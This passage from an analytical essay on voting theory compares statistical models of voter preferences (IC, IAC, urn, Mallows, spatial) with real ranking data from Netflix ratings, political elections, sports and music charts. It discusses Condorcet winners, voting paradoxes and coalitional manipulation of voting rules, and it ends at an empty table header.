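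Brandt and colleagues calculate that, under IAC, maximin elects a Condorcet loser in about 0.06% of large four-candidate elections. At that rate, the 11 million elections would have produced more than 6,000 cases, but there were none. They explain this by showing that, with four candidates, a Condorcet loser can win under maximin only if the other three form a cycle.

### Single-peaked profiles

Hardly any Netflix elections are single-peaked. With three candidates, a profile is single-peaked if at least one candidate is never ranked last, and 1,453 of the 14.0 million three-film elections met this condition. Only five of the four-film elections were single-peaked. Mattei and colleagues conclude that people judge films on more than one dimension.

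That is probably true, but the test is too strict to show it. A single unusual voter can stop a profile from being single-peaked, and every election has at least 350 voters. If each voter had just a 1% chance of ranking a particular film last, the chance that none of 600 voters did so would be only about 1 in 400. An electorate could therefore be very close to single-peaked and still fail the test.

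### How well the rules find the Condorcet winner

Mattei and colleagues compared four rules. 2-approval gives one point to each of a voter's top two candidates. Repeated alternative vote runs instant-runoff, removes the winner, and runs it again until all the candidates have a place, so its first winner is the instant-runoff winner. The other two rules were plurality and Borda. Averaged over the ten groups of films, Mattei's figures give these Condorcet efficiencies:

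| Rule | Three films | Four films |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated alternative vote | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Borda | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| Plurality | 96.5% | 94.4% |
| 2-approval | 87.8% | 92.1% |

Mattei and colleagues describe all the rules except 2-approval as about 95% efficient, but with three films, plurality misses the Condorcet winner about 14 times as often as instant-runoff.

With three candidates, 2-approval is the same as antiplurality, because approving two candidates amounts to voting against the third. Plurality and 2-approval both do considerably better on Netflix elections than in large electorates under IC or IAC. Under IC, each misses the Condorcet winner about a quarter of the time. Testing these rules only on IC and IAC would therefore greatly overstate how often they fail on the film ratings.

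The study also compared each rule's complete ranking with Copeland's. It reports that Borda and repeated alternative vote agree with Copeland about 98% of the time, but Mattei's tables show that this figure is an average Spearman correlation, not a share of elections. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and with three candidates, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.5. Borda's average of 0.979 therefore means that its ranking differed from Copeland's in at most about 4% of three-film elections. Repeated alternative vote averaged 0.998, so its ranking differed in fewer than 1%. Plurality's average fell from 0.927 with three films to 0.88 with four.

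### Adding voters to change a Borda result

Mattei and colleagues also tested how many manipulators it would take to make a losing film win under Borda. In 296,553 elections, they added manipulators one at a time, each ranking the chosen film first and the others from lowest to highest current score. Earlier work had proved that this method uses at most one more manipulator than the minimum.

In 99% of elections, the number of manipulators needed to make a film win was just over half of its deficit in Borda points. A film 100 points behind the winner, for example, needed 51. For a film in second place, this follows from how Borda assigns points. Each manipulator gives the chosen film two points, the third film one and the leader none, so the chosen film gains two points on the leader and one on the third film. The 99% figure is therefore due more to Borda scoring with three candidates than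 to how Netflix users rate films.

A film in third place can need more manipulators than half the number of points it is behind, because it must pass two rivals and every new ballot gives one of them a point. In the elections where this mattered, the third film was 873 points behind on average and needed 572 manipulators, compared with 437 if half the deficit had been enough.

The test measures how strong the winner's lead is. It doesn't show how often manipulation is possible, because it adds as many manipulators as needed, regardless of whether that many voters prefer the losing film.

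### Groups that could change the winner

Durand studies whether existing voters could change the result. A profile is open to coalitional manipulation if some group of voters could change their ballots to elect a candidate they all prefer to the winner, while everyone else votes sincerely. The three voters who could manipulate plurality in the nine-voter election are such a group.

Instant-runoff resisted manipulation best. In 95.87% of the Netflix profiles, and in 96.30% of profiles from 162 US elections for offices such as mayor, sheriff and city council, no group of voters could manipulate it. Several variants perform about as well, including one that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise. A voting rule can therefore be hard to manipulate and still elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

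Durand explains this resistance with the super Condorcet winner, a stronger kind of Condorcet winner. If the ballots are reduced to this candidate and any set of rivals, the candidate must have more than an average share of the first places, which means more than half against one rival, more than a third against two, and so on.

Suppose a group of voters tries to replace a super Condorcet winner with candidate D. To succeed under instant-runoff, they must get the winner eliminated while D is still in the race. Voters who rank the winner first among the remaining candidates prefer the winner to D, so they are not in the group and vote sincerely. The winner therefore keeps an above-average number of first places in every round and never comes last. Durand found a super Condorcet winner in 94.05% of the Netflix profiles, which accounts for nearly all the cases where instant-runoff resisted manipulation.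 In the nine-voter election, B was a Condorcet winner but not a super Condorcet winner, because it had only two of the nine first places.

Most other rules did much worse on Netflix profiles than on political ones. One reason is that political elections more often have a dominant candidate. A candidate was ranked first by a majority of voters in 37% of the political profiles but only 5% of the Netflix ones.

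### Why some rules need a stronger leader

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, reran the comparison with better algorithms and tested whether a very simple model, perturbed culture, could predict the results. In this model, each voter adopts one common ranking with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Like the Mallows model, it has one central ranking, but rankings close to it are no more likely than distant ones.

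In this model, every rule has a threshold for the probability that a voter adopts the common ranking. Below the threshold, a large electorate is almost always open to manipulation, and above it, the electorate almost never is. For example, under plurality with five candidates, if the probability is 10%, the leading candidate has 28% of first places, which is the 10% plus a fifth of the other 90%. About 45% of voters prefer any given rival to the leader, and they can elect that rival by all voting for them. If the probability is 30%, the leader has 44% and the rival's supporters make up only 35%, too few to elect the rival. The threshold is about 23%, where the two shares are equal.

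| Rule | Three candidates | Five candidates | Eleven candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plurality with a runoff | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Black | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The Netflix results mostly follow this table. Instant-runoff could be manipulated in fewer than 12% of profiles, whatever the number of films. Plurality with a runoff, which keeps only the top two candidates after the first count, is identical to instant-runoff with three films. It became easier to manipulate than maximin at seven or eight films, rather than the nine the model predicts. Rules in the same row had very similar rates, and plurality eventually did worse than Black's rule. The political elections gave nearly the same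 order, with lower rates overall.

The model was less accurate for some rules that depend heavily on lower places, such as antiplurality and Coombs. Durand suggests that Mallows might suit these rules better, because perturbed culture unrealistically gives extra last places only to the last candidate in the common ranking. Preliminary work indicates that instant-runoff's threshold is also zero under the Mallows model.

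The manipulation rates measure how often an opportunity to manipulate exists. Real voters would miss many of these opportunities, because the group has to know how everyone else will vote and coordinate its own ballots, sometimes by splitting them between candidates.

### Biases in Netflix elections

With five levels of stars, a user's ratings can strictly rank at most five films, so Mattei and colleagues' method cannot go beyond five. Durand's profiles have up to 11, but a user who rates 11 films must give some of them the same number of stars. Spreading the ratings as evenly as possible still leaves seven of the 55 pairs tied, or 15 if the user gives only three, four and five stars.

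Random tie-breaking probably makes manipulation look easier than it is. In the earlier example with 1,000 users, only 200 rated B above A, but tie-breaking gives B about 450 supporters. The extra 250 rated the two equally and have no real reason to help B win, but they are counted as voters who might join a group manipulating the election in B's favor. The political data have a similar problem because many voters ranked only a few candidates, and Durand completed their ballots at random.

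The strict method has a different bias, as it tends to keep elections between films that clearly differ in quality. Most people can easily rank *The Godfather* and *Mega Shark vs. Crocosaurus*, the example Mattei and colleagues give, but three films that nearly everyone rates at four or five stars produce few strict rankings and may not reach 350 votes. Clear differences in quality help every rule find the Condorcet winner.

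Users also choose what they watch. Those who expect to hate a horror film usually avoid it and so never rate it, which means its voters are mostly people who thought they might enjoy it. In a public election, by contrast, people can vote against a candidate they have always disliked. Both methods also require the same users to have rated every film in the set, which favours popular films and users who watch a lot, and probably removes some of the strongest disagreements.

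The number of elections also overstates the amount of evidence, because the elections share voters and films. The 14.0 million three-film elections contain about 12 billion votes from at most 480,189 people, or roughly 25,000 votes per user, and each film appears in more than 2,000 elections on average. Mattei and colleagues formed their groups of four-film elections at random, yet plurality's Condorcet efficiency ranged from 90.5% in one group to 97.1% in another. Hundreds of thousands of independent elections in each group would have given almost identical averages. Durand's method uses each film at most once among elections of the same size, but popular films return at other sizes, and users still vote in many elections.

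Unlike political candidates, films don't campaign, form parties or withdraw in each other's favour, and a user can enjoy all of them, so results from Netflix ratings may not apply to political elections. This is less of a concern for the finding that Condorcet winners are common, since 99.98% of the political profiles had one. Those profiles also support Durand's ordering of the rules. But neither collection provides much evidence about small committees, where a few votes can create a cycle, because every election in both has hundreds of voters or more.

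### What is still public

PrefLib's *Netflix Prize Data* (2013) contains only 200 of these elections, half with three films and half with four, all drawn at random from the first of Mattei and colleagues' ten groups. At the cycle rates found in that group, a sample of this size most likely contains no cycles, so anyone who wants to check the rarer results has to rebuild the elections from the original ratings.

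## Netflix elections compared with the two models

Mattei and colleagues compared the Netflix elections with statistical cultures by measuring how unevenly voters are spread over the possible rankings. Brandt and colleagues counted how often two voting paradoxes occur in generated elections and in the Netflix elections.

### Distance from a culture

Mattei and colleagues described each election by the share of voters who cast each possible ranking, and measured the Euclidean distance between those shares and the ones a culture predicts. With three candidates, the distance from IC ranges from 0, when all six rankings are equally common, to 0.91, when all voters agree.

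Besides IC, they tested two cultures that sort the rankings into pairs:

- Dual culture makes opposite rankings equally likely, so A > B > C is as common as C > B > A. It represents a society polarised over some issue.
- Uniform culture makes rankings with the same first choice equally likely, so A > B > C is as common as A > C > B. It represents voters who care about their favourite but not about the order of the rest. With four candidates, each pair consists of two rankings that differ only in the last two places.

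Neither model specifies how common each pair is. The study fits both models to each election separately, which in effect keeps each pair's total share of the vote and splits that share evenly within the pair.

In the nine-voter election from the first section, four voters rank A > B > C, three rank C > B > A and two rank B > C > A. Its distance from IC is 0.44. Dual culture gives the first two rankings 3.5 votes each and splits the other two votes between B > C > A and A > C > B, so the election's distance from it is only 0.18. Uniform culture moves half of each group to a ranking nobody cast, so the distance from it is 0.42.

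IC is a special case of both dual and uniform culture, so neither can be further from an election than IC is. Comparing dual and uniform culture with each other is more informative because both are equally flexible in fitting the votes.

### The film ratings are closest to uniform culture

Mattei and colleagues also generated about 1.4 million three-candidate and 1.1 million four-candidate elections with the urn model, using the same range of electorate sizes as the Netflix data. They measured how far the urn elections were from the three cultures but did not compare them directly with the Netflix elections. The table gives the average distances. For Netflix, it shows the lowest and highest averages among the ten groups of films.

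| Elections | IC | Dual culture | Uniform culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, three films | 0.29–0.34 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Urn, three candidates | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Netflix, four films | 0.22–0.30 | 0.18–0.24 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Urn, four candidates | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Uniform culture was the closest of the three models to the Netflix elections in every group. Mattei and colleagues attribute this to their use of strict rankings, which favours sets of films that differ clearly in quality.

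That explains why one film would get most of the first places, but not why the voters who put it first would split evenly over the other two, as uniform culture requires. If the three films differ in quality, most of those voters should also agree about second place. Uniform culture may be the closest only because the other two cultures fit so badly, and the study concludes that none of the cultures describes the data well.

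### A Mallows model at similar distances

Mattei and colleagues did not test the Mallows model, but its distances from the three cultures can be calculated from its formula. With three candidates and φ = 0.45, the most common ranking has 41.7% of the votes. The two rankings one swap away have 18.8% each, the two rankings two swaps away have 8.5% each, and the reverse ranking has 3.8%. These shares are 0.31 from IC, 0.29 from dual culture and 0.18 from uniform culture, all close to the Netflix figures.

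The same φ also works for four candidates. The Netflix rows in the next table are averages over the study's ten groups. The other rows are calculations from the models' formulas and do not appear in the study.

| Elections | IC | Dual culture | Uniform culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, three films | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Mallows, φ = 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Urn, α = 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
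| Netflix, four films | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Mallows, φ = 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Urn, α = 0.075 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Mallows elections are closest to uniform culture because two rankings that differ only in the last two places are one swap apart, so the less likely one is still 0.45 times as likely as the other. With three candidates, the reverse of the central ranking is three swaps away and only 0.09 times as likely as the central ranking. A shared order of quality with some noise therefore explains the pattern without assuming that voters are indifferent about the lower places.

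φ, rather than norm-φ, stays the same from three films to four, which is a little surprising. A φ of 0.45 is a norm-φ of 0.55 with three candidates and 0.49 with four. Holding norm-φ at 0.55 would put the four-candidate elections about 0.22 from IC, at the bottom of the Netflix range. But this is weak evidence for fixing φ in experiments, because a user counts as a voter in a four-film election only if they gave the films four different star ratings out of a possible five. The four-film elections therefore probably favour films that differ even more clearly in quality, which would increase agreement among voters whichever parameter suits film ratings in general.

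### Why the urn fits less well

Mattei and colleagues do not give the number of copies they added to the urn, but their distances suggest an α of 1. At that value, the Dirichlet limit for large electorates gives a root-mean-square distance of 0.5 from both dual and uniform culture, for any number of candidates. The mean distance is slightly lower, which fits the reported 0.47 for both three and four candidates. Mattei and colleagues say they followed a set-up by Toby Walsh, whose urn settings Skowron and colleagues considered too strongly correlated.

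With contagion this strong, one bloc often has a majority, so the large gap between the urn model and the Netflix elections is partly due to the choice of α. An urn model with less contagion can match the Netflix elections' distance from IC. The α required is about 0.13 with three candidates, which is slightly less contagion than under IAC, and about 0.075 with four.

However, no value of α can reproduce the other two distances. The urn model does not account for similarity between rankings, so a vote for A > B > C makes A > C > B no more likely than C > B > A. Urn elections are therefore equally far, on average, from dual and uniform culture at every α. Netflix elections are much closer to uniform culture, because people who agree on the best film tend to have similar views about the others.

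### What the average distances leave out

A model can match the three averages and still fit the data poorly. Two collections of elections can be equally far from IC but very different from each other, and an average can hide large differences between elections.

The results for another culture in the study, unequal unique probabilities, cast doubt on a single φ. This culture is built by relabelling the films in each election so that the most common ranking is always A > B > C, then pooling all the votes in a group to get one set of shares. If every election followed a Mallows model with the same φ, these shares would fit almost perfectly. But with three films they were 0.26 to 0.31 away, hardly better than IC, and with four films they were further away than IC in nine of the ten groups.

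The second result is odd, since a model fitted to the elections could have given every ranking equal probability, as IC does, if nothing else fit better. This may be partly because large elections count for more when votes are pooled, or the relabelling may not have aligned the rankings properly. Either way, the study does not support the idea that all the elections share one distribution.

The Netflix elections probably vary a lot. The study reports a standard error for each distance, but the numbers are far too large to be standard errors of averages over about a million elections. For the generated elections, they are close to the expected variance. If they are variances, the distance from IC among three-film elections has a standard deviation of about 0.12. An election one standard deviation above or below the average would correspond to a φ of roughly 0.3 or 0.6. Anyone imitating this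 collection with Mallows votes would need to draw a new φ for each election.

The study's IAC figures also look too low. It reports an average distance from IC of 0.23 for three-candidate IAC elections and 0.13 for four, but true IAC should give about 0.34 and 0.20. Drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each ranking and dividing each by the total would produce almost exactly the reported figures. This method is easily mistaken for choosing the shares uniformly at random, as IAC requires, but it makes even splits too common. If the study generated its IAC elections this way, they were much less lopsided than true IAC elections.

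Mattei and colleagues also tried to generate realistic elections, but they averaged the vote shares across elections without relabelling the films. Film labels are arbitrary, so one election's favourite is as likely to be called A as B or C, and averaging cancels out the agreement within each election. With three films, the generated elections were only 0.04 from IC, which is about what sampling noise would produce under IC itself.

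### Comparing paradoxes in models and ratings

Vote shares matter to someone choosing a voting rule only if they affect what the rule does. Brandt and colleagues tested for this effect more directly in their study of two paradoxes, which combined exact calculation, simulation and the four-film Netflix elections.

In the Condorcet loser paradox, a rule elects a candidate who loses to each of the others head-to-head. The study looked for it mainly under maximin, Young's rule and Dodgson's rule. These rules always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, but they can elect a Condorcet loser when there are four or more candidates.

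The agenda contraction paradox occurs when removing one or more losing candidates changes who wins. In the altered nine-voter election, A beats B by 5 to 4, B beats C by 6 to 3 and C beats A by 5 to 4. Under Borda, B wins with 10 points to A's 9 and C's 8. If C withdraws, A beats B and wins the election.

In most of their simulations with four candidates, Brandt and colleagues used electorates of up to 1,001 voters and drew 100,000 profiles for each model and electorate size. For Dodgson's rule, they also simulated elections with 9,999 voters. They set φ to 0.8 in the Mallows model. In the urn model, they added ten copies of the drawn ranking after each draw, which gives an α of about 0.42. They chose the high φ to represent voters who judge badly, which makes paradoxes more likely.

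Neither setting closely resembles the Netflix elections. The four-film elections are 0.26 from IC on average. A four-candidate Mallows model with φ = 0.8 is much closer to IC, at 0.07, while the urn elections average about 0.5 and are much more lopsided than the Netflix ones.

For IAC, the study also calculated some probabilities exactly, using software that counts the profiles in which a paradox occurs. The simulations matched these probabilities almost perfectly, so coding errors or too few samples are unlikely to explain the results.

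### Electing the Condorcet loser

The three Condorcet rules rarely produced the Condorcet loser paradox under any model. The highest rate was 2.2%, for maximin with three voters and four candidates under IAC. Young's rule peaked at about 1% and Dodgson's at about 0.01%.

Even the 2.2% exaggerates the danger, because the study counts a failure whenever the Condorcet loser is among the tied winners. These three ballots are an example:

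| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | D > A > B > C |
| 1 | B > C > A > D |
| 1 | C > A > B > D |

D loses to each of the others by 2 to 1. But A, B and C form a cycle, also by 2 to 1, so every candidate has one supporter in its worst pairwise contest and maximin declares a four-way tie. With three voters, every case must be a tie of this kind. Such ties occur in 56 of the 2,600 equally likely profiles, which gives the 2.2%. With random tie-breaking, D would win in only about 0.5% of elections.

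Large electorates have fewer ties, and the rate at which maximin elects a Condorcet loser falls to 0.06% under IAC. This can happen only when there is a Condorcet loser and no Condorcet winner, as in about 8% of large elections. With 50 or 51 voters, maximin's rate was highest under IC, at about 0.25%, and lowest under the spatial model. The paradox also becomes rarer with more candidates, and it never occurred in the simulations with 12 or more.

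None of the three rules elected a Condorcet loser in the Netflix elections, and the rarity of cycles does not seem to fully explain this. The counts in the next part suggest that roughly 14,000 Netflix elections have three films in a cycle that all beat a fourth. Under IAC, maximin elects the Condorcet loser in a little under 1% of such elections, and that rate would give about 100 cases in the Netflix elections.

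The likely reason is that the cycles in the ratings come from films with nearly equal support. Maximin can elect the fourth film only if its worst defeat is no heavier than the worst defeats of the other three. This cannot happen if those three are almost tied with one another and the fourth is clearly less popular. In IAC elections, the fourth candidate is often not much weaker than the rest.

Plurality did worse, electing the Condorcet loser in 12 of the 314 complete, tie-free PrefLib profiles that Brandt and colleagues checked.

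### Removing losing candidates

The agenda contraction paradox was far more common in the generated elections than in the Netflix elections, and its rate differed greatly between the two models. The table gives approximate rates for four candidates and large electorates. The urn figure for maximin is calculated from the Dirichlet limit, and the others come from the study.

| Rule | IAC | Urn (α = 0.42) | Mallows (φ = 0.8) |
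|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 8% | 4% | close to 0% |
| Maximin | 16% | 8% | close to 0% |
| Borda | 34% | 23% | close to 0% |

IC gave the highest rates, only slightly above IAC. Young's and Dodgson's rules behaved almost exactly like maximin. Under the Mallows model, the paradox disappeared as the number of voters increased and the majorities came to match the central ranking. It also disappeared under the spatial model for every rule except Borda, which kept failing in at least 20% of elections. Brandt and colleagues suspect that Borda often misses the Condorcet winner under this model.

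Apart from exact ties, the paradox occurs under maximin exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Maximin elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and that candidate still wins if any of the others drop out. Without a Condorcet winner, a sole maximin winner must lose to some other candidate head to head, so removing everyone except those two reverses the result. The exact limit of maximin's rate under IAC is 331/2,048, or 16.2%.

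Copeland has a lower rate of the paradox largely because it elects several candidates at once. In the altered nine-voter election, A, B and C each win one comparison, so Copeland declares a three-way tie. With no losing candidates to remove, the paradox cannot occur. The lower rate is of little use to an organisation filling a single post, because it would still need a tie-break, and whoever won it would have lost to one of the other two.

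The paradox is more common in small electorates when the number of voters is even, because pairs of candidates can then tie. With six candidates under IAC, Copeland's rate was 44% for 50 voters but 26% for 51. Testing only even numbers of voters would therefore make the rule look much worse.

### The Netflix counts

Brandt and colleagues had access to 54,650 four-film elections without a Condorcet winner, out of roughly 11 million. Removing losing films changed the result in 4,400 of them under Copeland (about 0.04% of all the four-film elections) and in 18,470 under maximin, Young's rule and Dodgson's rule (about 0.16%). Maximin's rate was 100 times as high under IAC and about 50 times as high under the urn model.

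Exact ties probably explain why maximin failed in only a third of the elections without a Condorcet winner. If two films tie with each other and both beat the other two, neither is a Condorcet winner. Under maximin they are joint winners, and removing the other films does not change the result. About 36,000 elections seem to be of this kind.

Estimates of how often the Netflix elections lack a Condorcet winner vary. Brandt and colleagues found 54,650 such elections, about 0.5% of the total. The cycle counts that Mattei and colleagues published in 2012 imply only about 0.2%, counting cycles that involve the top film. Ties would account for most of the difference. The tables in Mattei's thesis imply a higher figure of 98,681 elections, or about 0.9%. It is unclear why this is almost twice Brandt and colleagues' number, since both describe the same collection. All three percentages are far below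 the 16.2% for large four-candidate electorates under IAC.

Borda failed in 54,620 of the 54,650 elections without a Condorcet winner, the only ones Brandt and colleagues examined. They write that it "virtually always suffers" from the paradox on the Netflix data, but this applies only to those elections. Borda can also fail when there is a Condorcet winner. The thesis tables imply that it missed the Condorcet winner in about 420,000 four-film elections, and in each of these, removing all but two films would change the result. Its failure rate over the whole collection is therefore at least 4%, which is much lower than under IAC or the urn but still about 25 times the rate for maximin.

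In PrefLib's 314 profiles, Borda again did worst, with 17 occurrences of the paradox, compared with three under Copeland and one under each of the other three rules. Copeland did worse than maximin there, perhaps because PrefLib has many small electorates, in which pairwise ties are more common.

### Between the two models

Voting rules mostly behave on Netflix elections in a way that falls between their behavior on Mallows elections and on urn elections. The table compares the three-film Netflix elections with Mallows elections at φ = 0.45 with several hundred voters, and with large electorates under IAC (an urn model with α = 0.167). At these settings, the generated elections are about as far from IC as the Netflix elections are.

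| Result with three candidates | Mallows (φ = 0.45) | Netflix | IAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority cycles | almost 0% | 0.05% | 6.25% |
| Condorcet efficiency of instant-runoff | almost 100% | 99.8% | 96.9% |
| Condorcet efficiency of plurality | almost 100% | 96.5% | 88.1% |
| Condorcet efficiency of antiplurality | almost 100% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The Mallows model is closer than IAC to the Netflix ratings on every line of the table. It also correctly predicts that cycles almost never occur and that Condorcet rules are almost immune to both paradoxes in large electorates. IAC overstates every problem in the table, though it puts the three rules in the right order. Mattei and colleagues found much higher Condorcet efficiencies than Samuel Merrill had reported in 1984 from generated elections, and they thought Merrill's statistical models were the likely cause of the difference.

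The Mallows model is poorly suited to comparing voting rules because, at φ = 0.45, all three rules elect the Condorcet winner practically every time. In the Netflix elections, antiplurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner in one election in eight, and instant-runoff in one in 400. Varying φ between 0.3 and 0.6 would not help, because the rules still almost never disagree when there are several hundred voters.

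The mismatch probably comes from the way the Mallows model spaces the candidates. At φ = 0.45, each candidate beats the next one in the central ranking by 69% to 31%. Films are spaced less regularly, and two popular films may have almost equal support while a third is far behind. Ties in the ratings are evidence of this, since about one four-film election in 300 seems to have an exact tie between its leading films. Such a tie would practically never happen in a Mallows election with φ = 0.45 and 450 voters.

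Raising φ in the Mallows model makes close contests more common, but it brings all the candidates closer together, not only the leading two. The urn model produces close contests between some candidates and wide gaps between others, but only because of the sizes of its blocs. It also produces far too many cycles. A model that gives each candidate a separate strength, such as Plackett-Luce, could place two films close together and a third far behind. Neither study tested such a model on the Netflix elections.

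## How the models compare with other real rankings

In 2012, Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann fitted many statistical cultures to real ballots and favoured a spatial model, which places voters and candidates as points in a space of one or more dimensions. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest.

In a spatial model, three candidates at the corners of a triangle divide the plane into six regions, one for each ranking, and crossing from one region into the next swaps two candidates who are adjacent in the ranking. Similar rankings therefore come from voters who are close together. Unlike the Mallows model, a spatial model can put two candidates close together and a third far away, as seems to happen with films. A candidate can also be a compromise whom many voters rank second and few rank first.

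### Measuring how similar two elections are

A council election and a Tour de France have no candidates or voters in common, so a comparison between them has to ignore names. The most precise method matches the candidates and voters of one election with those of the other to minimize the total swap distance. This takes too long to compute with more than a few candidates, so Szufa and colleagues use a simpler measure, the positionwise distance.

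It starts from a frequency matrix, which gives the share of voters who put each candidate in each place. The nine-voter election from the first section has this matrix:

| Place | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 |
| Second | 0 | 7/9 | 2/9 |
| Third | 5/9 | 0 | 4/9 |

The next step is to pair each candidate with a candidate in the other election and calculate how far the votes must move to make their columns equal. Moving a share of the votes by one place adds that share to the total, and moving it by two places adds twice as much. The positionwise distance is the smallest total that any pairing gives.

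Suppose the other election is unanimous for A > B > C. A's 5/9 in third place must move up two places, which adds 10/9 to the distance. B's 2/9 in first place must move down one, which adds 2/9. C's votes add 8/9. The total is 20/9, and no other pairing of candidates gives a smaller total. Dividing by the largest possible distance, which is (m² − 1)/3 for m candidates, gives 0.83.

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues chose four extreme elections as reference points:

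- Identity: all voters cast the same ranking.
- Uniformity: every candidate takes every place equally often.
- Antagonism: half the voters cast one ranking and the other half cast its reverse.
- Stratification: all voters prefer the same half of the candidates to the rest, but within each half every candidate takes every place equally often.

The nine-voter election is closest to antagonism, at a distance of 0.21, because most voters put A first or last and B in the middle. It is 0.33 from uniformity and 0.83 from identity. Stratification is left out because it needs an even number of candidates. To draw a map of elections, a program calculates the distance between every two elections and plots each election as a dot, with similar elections close together.

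### Where real elections fall on the map

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues mapped 165 elections with ten candidates and 100 voters each, 15 from each of 11 real sources. The political sources included council elections in Glasgow and Aspen, Irish parliamentary elections, and votes held by trade unions and professional bodies. The other sources were cycling and skating results, and surveys about sushi, T-shirt designs and cities.

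The real elections filled only a small part of the map. Apart from some of the sports results, all were closer to uniformity than to identity, and none came near antagonism. As φ varied, the Mallows elections passed through the real ones, while the urn elections were on average far from them. However, the study drew α from a distribution with a mean of 0.8, so many of its urn elections had one dominant bloc. A lower α might have produced urn elections closer to the real ones.

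The study then found the norm-φ whose Mallows elections came closest to each type of real election. The table also gives the corresponding φ for ten candidates, interpolated from the study's conversion table. Distances are scaled so that identity and uniformity are 1 apart.

| Elections | Best norm-φ | φ for ten candidates | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Surveys | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
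| Sports | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

A single value of φ fits the political elections fairly well because they resemble each other. It fits the sports results much less well because they are spread over a larger part of the map. The surveys also differ from each other: the one about cities looked like a sample from IC, while the T-shirt survey was closer to stratification, because people often agreed on which designs were good without agreeing on their order.

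These fits cover only the Mallows model, so they can't show whether another model would come closer. Most of the political elections were also next to elections from spatial models with many dimensions.

### What the map leaves out

A flat map can't exactly show the distances between even the four reference elections. With many candidates, identity and uniformity are 1 apart. Antagonism is 0.75 from identity and 0.5 from uniformity, and stratification is 0.5 from identity and 0.75 from uniformity. A map that gets these five distances right puts antagonism and stratification at most 0.79 apart, but the true distance is 0.81. This error is small, but others can be large. Szufa and colleagues give the example of ten elections all equally far from each other, which no flat map can show. An election's position also depends on which other elections are on the map.

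The frequency matrix loses more important information. If three voters rank A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, each candidate takes each place once, so the matrix is the same as under uniformity, where all six rankings are equally common. But the three-voter election has a majority cycle, with each majority 2 to 1, while every pair is tied under uniformity. Two elections can therefore have a positionwise distance of zero even when only one of them shows Condorcet's paradox.

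The matrix also doesn't show whether any ballots are identical. Szufa and colleagues give two three-voter elections with the same matrix, one with three different ballots and the other with two identical ones. Identical ballots are the main feature of the urn model, so this map is not a good test of whether real voters form blocs that cast the same ballot.

To put real elections on the map, both studies had to complete the unfinished ballots and cut the number of candidates to ten. They extended an unfinished ballot one place at a time by copying the next choice of a random voter who had ranked the same candidates in the same order so far. If there was no such voter, they added a random candidate. This method assumes that voters who stopped early would have continued like those who ranked more candidates.

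They then kept only the ten candidates with the highest Borda scores, which can make an electorate look much more divided than it is. The profiles from the Giro d'Italia, a cycling race, have about 152 riders on average. In a Mallows election of that size with a norm-φ of 0.5, φ is about 0.96. The ten strongest candidates follow a ten-candidate Mallows model with the same φ, but with ten candidates that φ corresponds to a norm-φ of about 0.95, or nearly IC. This trimming may explain why the Giro elections were the only sports elections that did not lean towards identity.

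### Adding candidates to real rankings

With φ fixed, the share of candidate pairs on which voters disagree falls as the number of candidates grows. With norm-φ fixed, it stays the same. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy tested which of these happens in real rankings, using three sources with very different numbers of candidates:

- In American college football, each profile contains one week's rankings of the teams by various media outlets. Some profiles cover only the top division and others cover two, so the number of teams ranges from about 120 to 260.
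- Each Spotify profile contains one country's daily song charts for a month. After removing songs that missed a day, most profiles have between 50 and 160 songs.
- Each Tour de France profile contains the stage results of one year's race, leaving out riders who did not finish every stage. Most have between 20 and 140 riders.

Finding the Kemeny ranking for so many candidates would take too long, so they measured each profile's positionwise distance from identity instead. In all three sources, this distance stayed level as the number of candidates grew.

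In the Spotify charts, φ rises with the number of songs, although the share of disagreement hardly changes. The charts with 50 to 60 songs suggest a φ of about 0.6 and those with 160 suggest about 0.8, but the formula for the expected swap distance gives a norm-φ of about 0.10 in both cases. Using a fixed φ of 0.6 to generate 160-song charts would therefore produce less than half the right amount of disagreement.

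The football rankings are the most interesting test because the extra teams come mainly from a lower division. A fixed φ describes this situation, in which weaker candidates join at the bottom. The share of disagreement stayed level as teams were added, whereas with a constant φ, doubling the number of teams would roughly halve it.

However, none of these tests adds candidates to the same election. The longer Spotify profiles come from other months or countries, and the number of songs that remain depends on how stable the charts were. Only some media outlets rank both football divisions, so the larger football profiles also have different voters.

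All three sources also plausibly have a true order, based on the strength of the teams, the popularity of the songs or the ability of the riders. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy note this and consider the Mallows model suitable for that reason. The results support norm-φ for rankings of this kind, but they provide much less evidence about elections in which voters want different things.

### Sports results, charts and city rankings

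Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*, assembled 7,582 elections from sports, music charts and statistical indicators. Most of them did not involve actual voting. In a Formula 1 race, for example, each lap counts as one vote, with the drivers ranked by their times.

Twelve of the datasets were used to generate 500 elections each, with 15 candidates chosen at random and 30 votes drawn with replacement. Random selection avoids the bias that comes from keeping only the strongest candidates. The table shows how often there was a Condorcet winner and how often three rules elected that candidate.

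| Source | Has a Condorcet winner | Plurality | Borda | Instant-runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
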